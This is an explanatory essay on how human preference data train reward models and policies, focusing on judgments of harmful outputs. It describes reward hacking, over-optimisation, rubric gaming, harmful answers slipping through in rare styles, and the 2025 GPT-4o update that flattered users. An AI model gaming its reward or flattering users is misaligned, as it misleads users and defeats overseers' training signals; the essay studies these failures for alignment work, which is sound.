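# Human judgments on harmful AI outputs: why preference learning needs them and what they cost

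## How does a model learn which outputs people prefer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI language model on people's judgments about the text it produces. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. That text includes abuse, falsehoods and instructions for crime, so a model that predicts it well can produce all of those. Developers therefore add a later stage, in which people compare the model's outputs and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's popularity to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, which used people's preferences in place of a written goal. This approach is useful for language because people can often judge qualities that they can't define. In the paper's example, most people can say which of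 two answers is funnier, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer funny.

Suppose a user asks a model for help planning a bank robbery. One response declines and asks whether the user is having money trouble. The other starts a plan by listing things to find out about the branch. A person reads both and marks the refusal as better. The plan is a harmful output, meaning text that the people collecting the data classify as causing or enabling harm. The person's choice is one item of preference data, a record of which of two or more outputs somebody judged better or worse.

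What does that choice teach? It puts the refusal above the plan. It leaves open how much worse the plan is, and how it would compare with a plan that involved shooting the guards. Training has to turn a great many records like this one, each holding very little, into a model's behaviour towards requests that no annotator ever saw. (An annotator is a person paid to write prompts or to judge outputs.)

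### From a choice to a score

The process starts by sampling two outputs from a language model for the same prompt. The outputs can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in live conversations at the AI company Anthropic. At every turn, the annotator chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from there.

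The interface let annotators mark how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used that information only to throw out the weakest preferences. Every remaining comparison counted equally, so a preference for the refusal would have counted the same whether the annotator found the robbery plan appalling or slightly worse.

The developer then fits a reward model, which is a model trained on preference data to give any output a single score. (Some papers call it a preference model.) Its use is that it can score outputs nobody has read, and the last step of training generates far more of those than people could judge. To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. Then

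P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 50% of the time. That rises to about 73% when A scores 1 point higher, 88% when it scores 2 points higher, and 98% when it scores 4 points higher. Bai and colleagues equate one point of score to about 174 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Each record has a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the recorded choice. Suppose the reward model scores the refusal 2 points above the plan. The loss is then 0.13 if the annotator preferred the refusal and 2.13 if the annotator preferred the plan. The adjustment to the scores is proportional to 1 − P, so a record that contradicts the reward model changes them about seven times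 as much as one that agrees with it. Pairs that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

Only differences between scores have meaning, because adding 100 to both r(A) and r(B) leaves the probability unchanged. A score of −3 therefore doesn't mean an output is bad, and zero doesn't mark where harm begins. Bai and colleagues describe the raw scores as "not directly meaningful", so they compared score differences when they tested their reward models for gender bias.

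If every record compares two responses to the same prompt, one could add 100 to the score of every response to the robbery request, change no other scores, and fit the data equally well. The records therefore contain no direct evidence on whether the worst answer about robbing a bank is worse than the worst answer about poisoning a relative. A single network scores all prompts, so it will still rank these two answers, but no comparison in the data tests that ranking.

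The formula also assumes that each output has one underlying score, shared by everyone, and that people's choices scatter around it. The fitted score is the same whether an 88% preference comes from annotators who all lean the same way but sometimes make mistakes, or from a crowd in which 88 people in 100 are sure of one answer and 12 are sure of the other. The formula still predicts annotators' choices reasonably well. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. They claim this only for text like the training data.

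### From a score to behaviour

In the last step, the developer trains the policy, a language model, to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This repeats many thousands of times.

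Developers usually add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep the policy close to the original model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the outputs the policy now produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original one. The policy is trained to maximise its average score minus β times this divergence, where the developer chooses β. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the original model and the less it can change to raise its score.

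In the ideal result, each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If the refusal and the robbery plan start out equally likely, β is 1, and we ignore all other outputs, a score gap of 2 lowers the plan's probability to about 12%, and a gap of 6 lowers it to about 0.25%. A harmful output therefore becomes rarer but never impossible. How rare it becomes depends on the size of the gap, so it matters whether the reward model gets the very low scores right, and not just the order of the outputs.

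Real training only approaches that ideal. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score took about four times the divergence.

Over-optimisation happens when a developer trains a policy so heavily against a reward model that the policy's score keeps rising while people's approval of its outputs falls. A reward model approximates human judgment from limited data, and Chaudhari and colleagues stress that it gives wrong scores to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Training a policy to score highly therefore pushes it towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two sets of scores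 agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to this effect. The test probably understates the problem, because both halves of the data came from the same pool of annotators and the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both reward models share.

A related failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Users in small trials had liked the new version, but the company began withdrawing it within days of its release. The clicks were a poor measure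 of what was good for users. This was not strictly over-optimisation, because users' measured approval had not fallen.

Some developers skip the reward model and reinforcement learning by using direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). The score r therefore equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a constant that cancels when two outputs are compared. The developer can substitute this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to people's choices. The method uses the same preference data as a reward model would, including any gaps in them.

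### The forms a judgment can take

Choosing the better of two outputs is only one way to judge them. The table applies five forms to the robbery request.

| Form of judgment | What the annotator records | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better | The refusal | How far apart the two are, and whether either is acceptable |
| Pick the worse | The plan | The same |
| Rate on a scale | Refusal 6 out of 7, plan 1 out of 7 | Whether another annotator's 1 means the same thing |
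| Label as harmful or not | Plan harmful, refusal not | Any difference between two harmful plans |
| Assign a severity grade | Plan high, medium or low | Differences within a grade |

An annotator who picks the worse of two outputs gives the same information as one who picks the better, because either choice ranks the pair. Bai and colleagues used both methods. Annotators who were asking for ordinary help chose the more helpful and honest response. Those who were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get a model to produce harmful outputs in order to find and correct them, chose the more harmful one. The methods differed in practice because each conversation continued from the chosen response, so the red-teaming conversations moved towards more harmful material.

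An annotator can also rank more than two outputs at once. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to a prompt, and a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons. The same people also scored the responses against prepared lists of criteria. Bai and colleagues point out that Google collected ratings instead of comparisons for LaMDA, an earlier dialogue model.

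A single record needs a grade or a scale to show severity, meaning how bad a harmful output is compared with other harmful outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses 100 hand-built pairs of prompt and response to check an automated safety critic. Of these, 43 were of high severity, 38 medium and 19 low. Such grades place the robbery plan and a poisoning plan on one scale, which comparisons within a single prompt cannot do.

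Ratings can be converted into comparisons, at least where the ratings differ, but a single comparison can't be converted back into ratings. When a person prefers one response to another, both may be fine or both may be terrible.

### Where human preference data enter in 2025 and 2026

The large developers now combine human comparisons with written rules and AI feedback, in which a model judges outputs in place of a person, usually by following written principles. The developers' own documents vary in how much detail they give about how much of each they use.

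Google's documents are the most explicit about using human preference data. The *Gemini 2.5* technical report (2025) describes a reward for reinforcement learning that combines a reward model built from human preference data with a critic, a second model prompted to grade responses by set criteria. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preference data among the material for the later stages of training, along with instruction-following examples and reinforcement learning data. Google (2026) gives the same list in the version filed under July of its summary of Gemini training data for the European Union.

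*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models and describes itself as having "a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic still has people compare outputs. In the June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model and its safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the company reports engaging workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card's section on these workers doesn't include the number of judgments they make or how many concern harmful outputs. Anthropic (2026) also lists user feedback as a possible part of the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September.

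OpenAI's documents are less clear on this point. The company trains its models to follow a public rulebook, the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that no single method teaches all the behaviour in it. In 2025 the reward signals the company listed included correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses on reasoning. It says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to think before it answers, which lets it follow written policies, and it does not mention human preference data. Neither does OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which lists user conversations, text generated by other models, and data that OpenAI and its vendors create. These omissions are only weak evidence that OpenAI does not use preference data, because the summary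 is a form about where data came from, and vendor-made data could easily include comparisons.

Earlier human comparisons can also influence a model that judges outputs by written principles, even when no person reads those outputs. In the collective alignment study, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four responses that the participants ranked, using only the Model Spec as its guide. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. But OpenAI had earlier trained that model on data related to human preferences, and thought this had probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec.

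## Can the worst be inferred from judgments on acceptable outputs?

To spare annotators from harmful outputs, a developer could show them only acceptable ones, such as two decent recipes, or a kind refusal and a curt one. The reward model would learn what makes one acceptable answer better than another. It would then have to score the robbery plan even though nobody had compared a robbery plan with anything. It might score the plan correctly, but the comparisons don't guarantee this.

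### Outputs that nobody compared

The training loss is a sum over records, and each term contains only the scores of the two outputs in that record. If no record includes a robbery plan, the plan's score appears nowhere in the loss, so giving it −10 fits the data exactly as well as giving it +10. Because the same network scores every output, learning about recipes will still change the plan's score, but possibly in the wrong direction.

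A model can sometimes infer the score of the worst output from judgments on acceptable ones. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of successful extrapolation. A model describes each of three outputs by two features, and the middle output's features are the average of the other two's. If scores are weighted sums of features, the middle score must also be the average of the other two. The paper uses this to explain how training can favour a best output that is missing from the data. The same algebra applies to a worst output that is missing. Suppose annotators score a polite answer 1 point above a brusque one, and the brusque answer's features are the average of the polite answer's and an abusive answer's. The model will then score the abusive answer 2 points below the polite one, even though no annotator has read it.

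Rudeness may well lie on a line like that, but much dangerous content doesn't. Among acceptable answers, people tend to prefer the detailed, well-organised one that does what the user asked. A competent robbery plan has all of those qualities, so a reward model that simply extended these preferences would score the plan above a refusal. The next section reviews evidence on how often real reward models make such mistakes.

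### Worse, but by how much?

Suppose that annotators do see harmful outputs, each beside a refusal. All 100 annotators prefer the refusal to an insult, and all 100 prefer it to dangerous instructions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so no finite gap fits best. If the refusal scores 0, the insult −5 and the instructions −10, the total loss over the 200 records is about 0.68. Swapping the two bad scores gives the same total. The data therefore don't rank the two bad outputs, and their final order depends on how the network generalises and when training stops.

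Comparing the insult directly with the instructions would show which one people consider worse. If 90 people in 100 chose the instructions, the fitted gap would be about 2.2 points. But that number measures how widely people agree, not how much harm they expect. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum add that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate even the rate of agreement.

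More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what various kinds of data could reveal about people's true rewards if the supply were unlimited. When people compare single outputs and never make mistakes, their choices reveal only the order of the outputs. Scores of 0, −1 and −2 predict the same choices as scores of 0, −1 and −1,000. If people instead make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, more often for closer pairs, the rate of mistakes reveals the size of each gap, so error-prone annotators are more informative than perfect ones. This requires that precise pattern of mistakes and many repetitions of every comparison, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other patterns don't reveal the gaps. The method is least useful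 for the worst outputs, because when annotators unanimously reject an output, there are no mistakes from which to estimate the gap.

Choices between gambles can reveal how much worse one output is than another. For example, someone might have to choose between a certain insult and a gamble with a 1% chance of dangerous instructions and a 99% chance of a refusal. If they find the two equally bad, and the refusal counts as 0 and the insult as −1, then the instructions count as −100. Skalse and colleagues show that enough choices of this kind determine the rewards, except for the unit and the zero point. In principle, people could answer from a description instead of reading the instructions, though asking about imagined behaviour has its own difficulties.

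### When the size of a harm changes the decision

Severity matters once a policy has to take risks. Suppose a helpful answer is worth +1, a refusal 0 and a severe harm −100, and that answering an ambiguous request has a 98% chance of helping and a 2% chance of causing the severe harm. The expected value of answering is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the policy should refuse. But if the reward model scores the severe harm at −1, answering appears to be worth 0.98 − 0.02 = +0.96, almost as much as an answer that is certain to help.

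With the correct score for the harmful output, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only while the chance of harm is below about 1%. With the wrong score, the threshold is 50%. Both reward models rank the helpful answer first, the refusal second and the harmful output last, so a test that counts correctly ordered pairs would score them equally.

The same thing happens when training trades off one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two candidate models, one that corrects a hazardous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another that slightly improves the answers to two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. If the developer counts wins, the second model wins two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only better-or-worse choices can always pick the model people would prefer, because the same choices are consistent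 with different strengths of preference. They also tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. Training gave up performance on some prompts to improve it on others, with no information about which mattered more.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such valuations, and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the valuations predicted held-out valuations with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This is decent evidence that people can express the strength of a preference, but weaker evidence that they can do so for extreme harm. The sums were hypothetical,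 and the printed example of a highly valued improvement replaces a spreadsheet error message with a real answer. Annotators also still have to read a harmful response to value its replacement.

Some of the problem lies in how developers add up scores. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, usually with a weight for each, and some developers use the weighted total as the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a policy trained on such a total learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying several easy ones. In medicine, its answers covered more of the criteria but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged by physicians' criteria kept out of training. Grouping criteria into sets, with every criterion in a set required, made answers more appropriate without reducing coverage. Written rules can therefore carry some information about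 severity that comparisons lack, but only if their writers already know which failures are critical.

### What a low average error guarantees

Developers can't check every score, so they test a reward model on a sample and report its average accuracy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues ask when a low average error ensures a good policy. They measure failure by regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst achievable rewards. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

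They call a distribution of training data safe if a low average error on it always leads to low regret. This must hold for every reward model whose average error is within a chosen limit, ε, and for every policy that is optimal for that reward model. A single reward model that meets the limit but has an optimal policy with high regret makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

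The first result is that if every possible output has some chance of appearing in the training data, a strict enough limit on the reward model's error makes the distribution safe. But the derived limit shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest output. There are so many possible texts that most have a minute probability, so no developer could train a reward model to the required accuracy.

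A reward model whose average error is below a fixed limit ε can still train a harmful policy. Suppose a bad policy produces only outputs that together make up less than ε of the training data, and the reward model gives those outputs the top score but is right about everything else. Its average error stays below ε because those outputs are so rare, yet the policy that maximises its scores produces only those outputs. For example, if they account for 1 in 2,000 training examples and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the reward model can be perfect on the other 1,999 and still train a thoroughly harmful policy.

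Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot asked how to build a bomb. The training data teach the reward model to score refusals above harmful answers. But harmful answers come in many styles, including different languages or, in their deliberately silly example, text with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will probably be very rare in the data. The reward model can overrate answers in that style with almost no increase in its average error, and the policy can then learn to give them.

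Collecting judgments on the rare style would close one gap, but every possible distribution of data is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no outputs in common. With an error limit of 1%, 100 such policies are enough, because their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one must have a share of 1% or less. Even a developer who collects judgments on harmful outputs therefore has no mathematical guarantee of safety, unless the reward model also generalises well from one style to another.

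Fluri and colleagues also prove that, in RLHF with a KL penalty, where annotators compare outputs sampled from the original model, the data are still unsafe if every prompt has a bad output that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to produce. A high enough score can outweigh the penalty. With β equal to 1, an output that originally appeared once in a million times needs a score about 14 points above the rest to make up half of the new policy's outputs. Annotators would almost never see such an output, so their choices do little to prevent that score.

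These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they present the work as only weak evidence that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. The theorems show that a reward model can do well on an average test and still have a hidden error of this kind, but they don't estimate how often training produces such a model.

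### Which outputs the data must cover

Coverage describes how well the labelled examples represent the outputs on which the reward model will be used. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coefficient. They divide a policy's probability of producing an output by the probability of the same output under the model that generated the data, then average this ratio over the outputs the policy produces. A policy identical to that model has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives an answer found in one data sample in a thousand has a coefficient of 1,000, and evaluating it reliably takes correspondingly more data.

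A learner that directly maximizes its reward model's estimates may choose any policy the model overrates, so its data have to cover all the candidate policies, including terrible ones. Pessimism relaxes this requirement. A pessimistic learner scores each output at the low end of the range that the data allow. Suppose the data place a refusal between 0.9 and 1.1. The robbery plan has an estimated score of 3, but nobody has compared it with anything, so its true score could be anywhere from −7 to 13. An ordinary learner picks the plan because its estimate is higher, while a pessimistic learner compares the low ends, 0.9 and −7, and picks the refusal.

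The pessimistic learner avoided the plan because the data didn't cover it, without being told the plan was harmful. This seriously challenges the claim that training needs judgments on harmful outputs, and the theory behind it is well developed. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes how, with pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, used as the standard of comparison, instead of every policy. Huang and colleagues add that the resulting policy does about as well as the best policy the data cover, and never much worse than the original model.

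Pessimism is much harder to apply to a language model than to three outputs on paper. The learner needs a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty for any text, and Huang and colleagues think that obtaining one efficiently is perhaps the greatest barrier. Pessimism also penalises unfamiliar outputs that are harmless, so a dataset with narrow coverage would yield an overly cautious policy. It fails when the reward model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, for instance about a dangerous answer that closely resembles helpful ones in the data.

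The KL penalty is an easy but partial substitute for human judgments on harmful outputs. Song and colleagues show that its effect depends on how it is applied. Direct preference optimisation applies the penalty only through the outputs in the data, so a small error on those outputs can make one that nobody judged likely. Suppose there are three possible outputs and the original model produces only the first two, so annotators never see the third. If the scores implied by the trained policy are each 0.1 too low on the first two, their probabilities sum to less than one and the third output receives the remainder. That remainder is about 10% with β at 1 and about 63% with β at 0.1.

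Reinforcement learning with a reward model avoids this failure because it computes the KL penalty on outputs sampled from the policy. Any probability on the third output would make the penalty infinite. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores are bounded, the policy stays within a fixed KL distance of the original model. The data then need to cover only the outputs that policies within that distance can produce, whereas direct preference optimisation needs data that cover every possible output.

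The reachable set can still be very large. A KL divergence of 10 allows a policy to produce, half the time, an output that the original model produced once in a billion times. Huang and colleagues conclude that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation and propose adding a chi-squared penalty. This penalty grows with the ratio of new to old probability, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. The chi-squared divergence of the policy above would be more than 100 million. Song and colleagues had conjectured that a KL penalty alone can't match what pessimism achieves when the data cover only one good policy. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example of this kind of failure in a single-decision problem, although the learner there observes rewards directly rather than preferences.

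If the original model already produces abuse or criminal advice often, a penalty for moving away from that model offers little protection against those outputs. But they will then also turn up among the samples that annotators compare, unless the developer filters them out.

### A policy that can always refuse

The gamble in the severity example arose because the policy couldn't determine whether its answer would cause harm. If it can determine this, and a harmless option such as a refusal is always available, it never has to choose between an insult and dangerous instructions. It then only has to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, and how the harmful outputs rank against each other doesn't matter.

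Skalse and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a reward does no harm when every candidate reward leads to the same behaviour. With β at 1, scoring a harmful output 20 points below the refusal makes it about 500 million times rarer relative to the refusal, and lowering the score by another 2,000 points would change almost nothing. On this view, a developer could collect judgments on barely unacceptable outputs without anyone having to read the worst ones.

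I think this argument answers the demand for a full ranking of harms. But it doesn't justify showing annotators only acceptable outputs, because those data lie entirely on one side of the boundary. Extending the boundary from mildly harmful outputs to severe ones also brings back the problem of generalisation, since the severe ones may have styles not found among the mild ones.

A slightly wrong boundary also causes more trouble than its error rate suggests. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N candidate outputs and returns the one with the highest score. A developer can add a safety filter that first removes candidates it classes as harmful. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies what happens when the filter makes mistakes. Choosing the highest score may favour the harmful outputs that the filter wrongly accepts. If 1% of candidates are harmful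 outputs that the filter accepts, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the reward model scores those outputs above the rest, the system will return one in most batches.

A model that refuses at the slightest risk is a poor assistant, because it fails users with innocent questions about things like medicine doses. For ambiguous requests, where the model should start refusing depends on how bad the harm would be. This severity accounted for the earlier difference between refusing at a 1% risk and refusing at 50%.

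Data on which responses are safe or unsafe don't seem to be enough to teach a reward model which violations are worse. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a reward model on classifying responses as safe or unsafe, and separately on ordering them by the severity of the violation. Extra training data with severity levels accounted for most of the improvement in ordering, but not in classification. The severity test pairs came largely from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result shows that the model learned the intended order, but not that the order would carry over to new kinds of harm.

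### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that developers should concentrate on the best outputs rather than the worst, because over-optimisation comes mainly from failing to tell excellent outputs from very good ones.

Zhang and colleagues start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the true rewards of the original model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model's scores are spread the same way but possibly in the wrong order, then with β at 0.1 the highest-scoring tenth of outputs will make up 63% of the new policy's outputs, and the lowest-scoring tenth less than 0.01%. Ranking the bad outputs in the wrong order among themselves therefore hardly changes the policy. They calculate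 that a reward model which correctly ranks only the top 10% of outputs quickly approaches the best possible results as training moves the policy moderately far from the original model.

Their experimental results are consistent with this. They had one language model write rubrics for grading answers, then improve the rubrics by looking for differences between pairs of responses. Policies trained with the improved rubrics did better when the pair came from a stronger model than when it came from a weaker one. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a policy scored 0.300 with the initial rubrics, 0.351 with rubrics improved using four varied pairs of strong responses, and 0.291 with rubrics improved using a single pair of weaker responses. Over-optimisation also began later with the better rubrics.

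*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports the broader idea that some ranking errors do more damage than others. Some don't harm the policy, and a few improve it. Accuracy measures that account for this usually predict the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy does, although the relationship can still be weak.

The low-reward region, the set of possible outputs that people would rate very badly, still matters because the weights in Zhang and colleagues' theorem depend on the score the reward model gives an output, not the score it deserves. If the reward model places a harmful output at the top, the error is among the highest scores. Their calculation for mistakes about bad outputs leaves this case out, since it reverses the order within the worst group but keeps the whole group at the bottom.

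Their formula also covers the missing case. If the reward model swaps the worst 1% of outputs with the best 1% and β is 0.1, about 9.5% of the policy's outputs come from the worst group. At a β of 0.01, which lets the policy optimize the score more aggressively, the share rises to 63%. If the reward model had only misranked the worst 1% among themselves, that group would have made up about 5 outputs in a million at a β of 0.1. Mistaking a terrible output for an excellent one can ruin the policy, even though misranking two terrible outputs is usually a minor error.

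Comparisons between excellent responses can't expose that mistake, because none of them includes the harmful output. Zhang and colleagues' results contain a hint of this. When the model that revised the rubrics was given weaker pairs, it was somewhat more likely to add penalties and prohibitions, and about twice as likely to correct errors in the rubric. Even those weaker responses came from a capable model answering medical questions, so they were far from dangerous text.

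Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong when a reward mostly measures good qualities. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. They trained a policy on medical questions with such rubrics, using a strong model to check the criteria. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

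Mahmoud and colleagues studied poor answers rather than dangerous ones, used models as judges, and describe the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline as a correlation. Still, in their experiment, the judges using the rubric gave high scores to outputs that they rated worse without it. Their explanation is that people can list what a good answer should include, but not every way an answer can go wrong.

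To find a harmful output that the reward model overrates, the developer needs a judgment of that output from outside the reward model. The developer can sample from the policy as it trains and judge the highest-scoring outputs, which targets the errors training is about to exploit without surveying the whole low-reward region. A pessimistic learner might avoid some of those outputs without anyone judging them, but the developer would not learn which were harmful and which were merely unfamiliar.

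## How accurate are reward models on harmful outputs?

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on ordinary requests for help did "significantly worse than chance" on comparisons involving harmful outputs. They had one set of helpfulness comparisons, from annotators asking the model for help, and one set of harmlessness comparisons, from annotators red-teaming it. They trained reward models on mixtures of the two, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. They then measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that people judged better, using held-out pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the models trained only on helpfulness fell below that on the harmlessness pairs. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them.

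A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to harm would score about 50%. One that scores well below that must have learned a preference that carries over to harmful requests but favors the wrong responses there. This is probably a preference for responses that do what the user asked, which would also make a reward model overrate the robbery plan. Reward models trained only on harmlessness likewise did much worse than chance on helpfulness, presumably because they gave high scores to refusals.

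Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved the problem, especially in larger models. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The large ones did well on both kinds of comparison across a wide range of mixtures, while the small ones needed a more even balance. Bai and colleagues also tried making each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much in training. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a reward model may in effect classify the request as harmful or ordinary, then score the response accordingly, and that larger models may classify requests better.

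A reward model trained on both kinds of data also scored harmful replies significantly lower than harmless ones in another dataset, Bot Adversarial Dialogues. This dataset has a few thousand conversations between people and an AI system, with each AI reply labeled as harmful or not. The harmful replies were probably quite different from the training data, so this is decent evidence that judgments on one set of harmful outputs carry over to another. But the result compares whole distributions of scores, so some harmful replies could still have scored well. The reward model had also learned from more than 40,000 red-teaming comparisons, and the result doesn't show that it could have done this without them.

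On another test, which covered helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the reward model picked the better response 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% that another team had reported for people. It was confidently wrong in three cases, all concerning honesty, and each time it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer was a subtly inaccurate explanation of how US presidential elections work. Researchers had written that answer by hand, while the reward model had trained only on machine-written responses, so unfamiliarity may explain the mistake.

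### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers now compare reward models on public benchmarks. The first widely used one was *RewardBench* (2024), whose safety section tests whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain similar words. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses it, along with RM-Bench, which tests whether polished style can outweigh substance and includes 441 safety items.

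Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts for *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. In most sections, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. They evaluated more than 100 reward models, including general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. The table shows the range of scores among the 21 leading models they list. It omits a sixth section, on questions with many right answers, which uses a different scoring rule.

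| Section | Response that should score highest | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A refusal, against three responses that comply | 88.1–96.9% |
| Focus | An on-topic answer, against three that miss the question | 80.5–98.4% |
| Factuality | An accurate answer, against three with errors | 67.4–87.2% |
| Mathematics | A correct solution, against three wrong ones | 61.7–89.8% |
| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys a constraint, against three that don't | 35.0–66.3% |

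On these figures, leading reward models are more accurate on harmful outputs than on most ordinary ones. They have clearly learned to score refusals above compliance, whereas the helpfulness-only models of 2022 did the reverse. But the safety section tests little else. Every item has one refusal and three responses that comply, so a reward model that always gave refusals the highest score would get 100%. No item tests whether a reward model can tell which of two harmful answers is worse. Some requests are also fairly mild, such as the printed example, a request for instructions on building a homemade tattoo gun.

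The section has 450 items, and the most accurate listed model got about 14 of them wrong. Even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.7%, so a model with that score could still make rare errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 candidate answers, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly with benchmark scores (0.87, where 1 is perfect). The tasks covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so this doesn't establish that a high safety score leads to safer behaviour. The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy being trained when the two had started from different language models.

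Accuracy is much lower on pairs that people compared in ordinary data collection. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on two datasets of human safety judgments. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 63.3% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 68.8% for BeaverTails. Size alone can't explain the gap from the benchmark, because several of the leading models there have 8 billion parameters or fewer. It is more likely that the pairs are harder. When annotators compare whatever a model produces, both responses may be refusals or both may be compliant, and the reward model must then predict a finer judgment. The reward models also had different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

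### Every word as an answer

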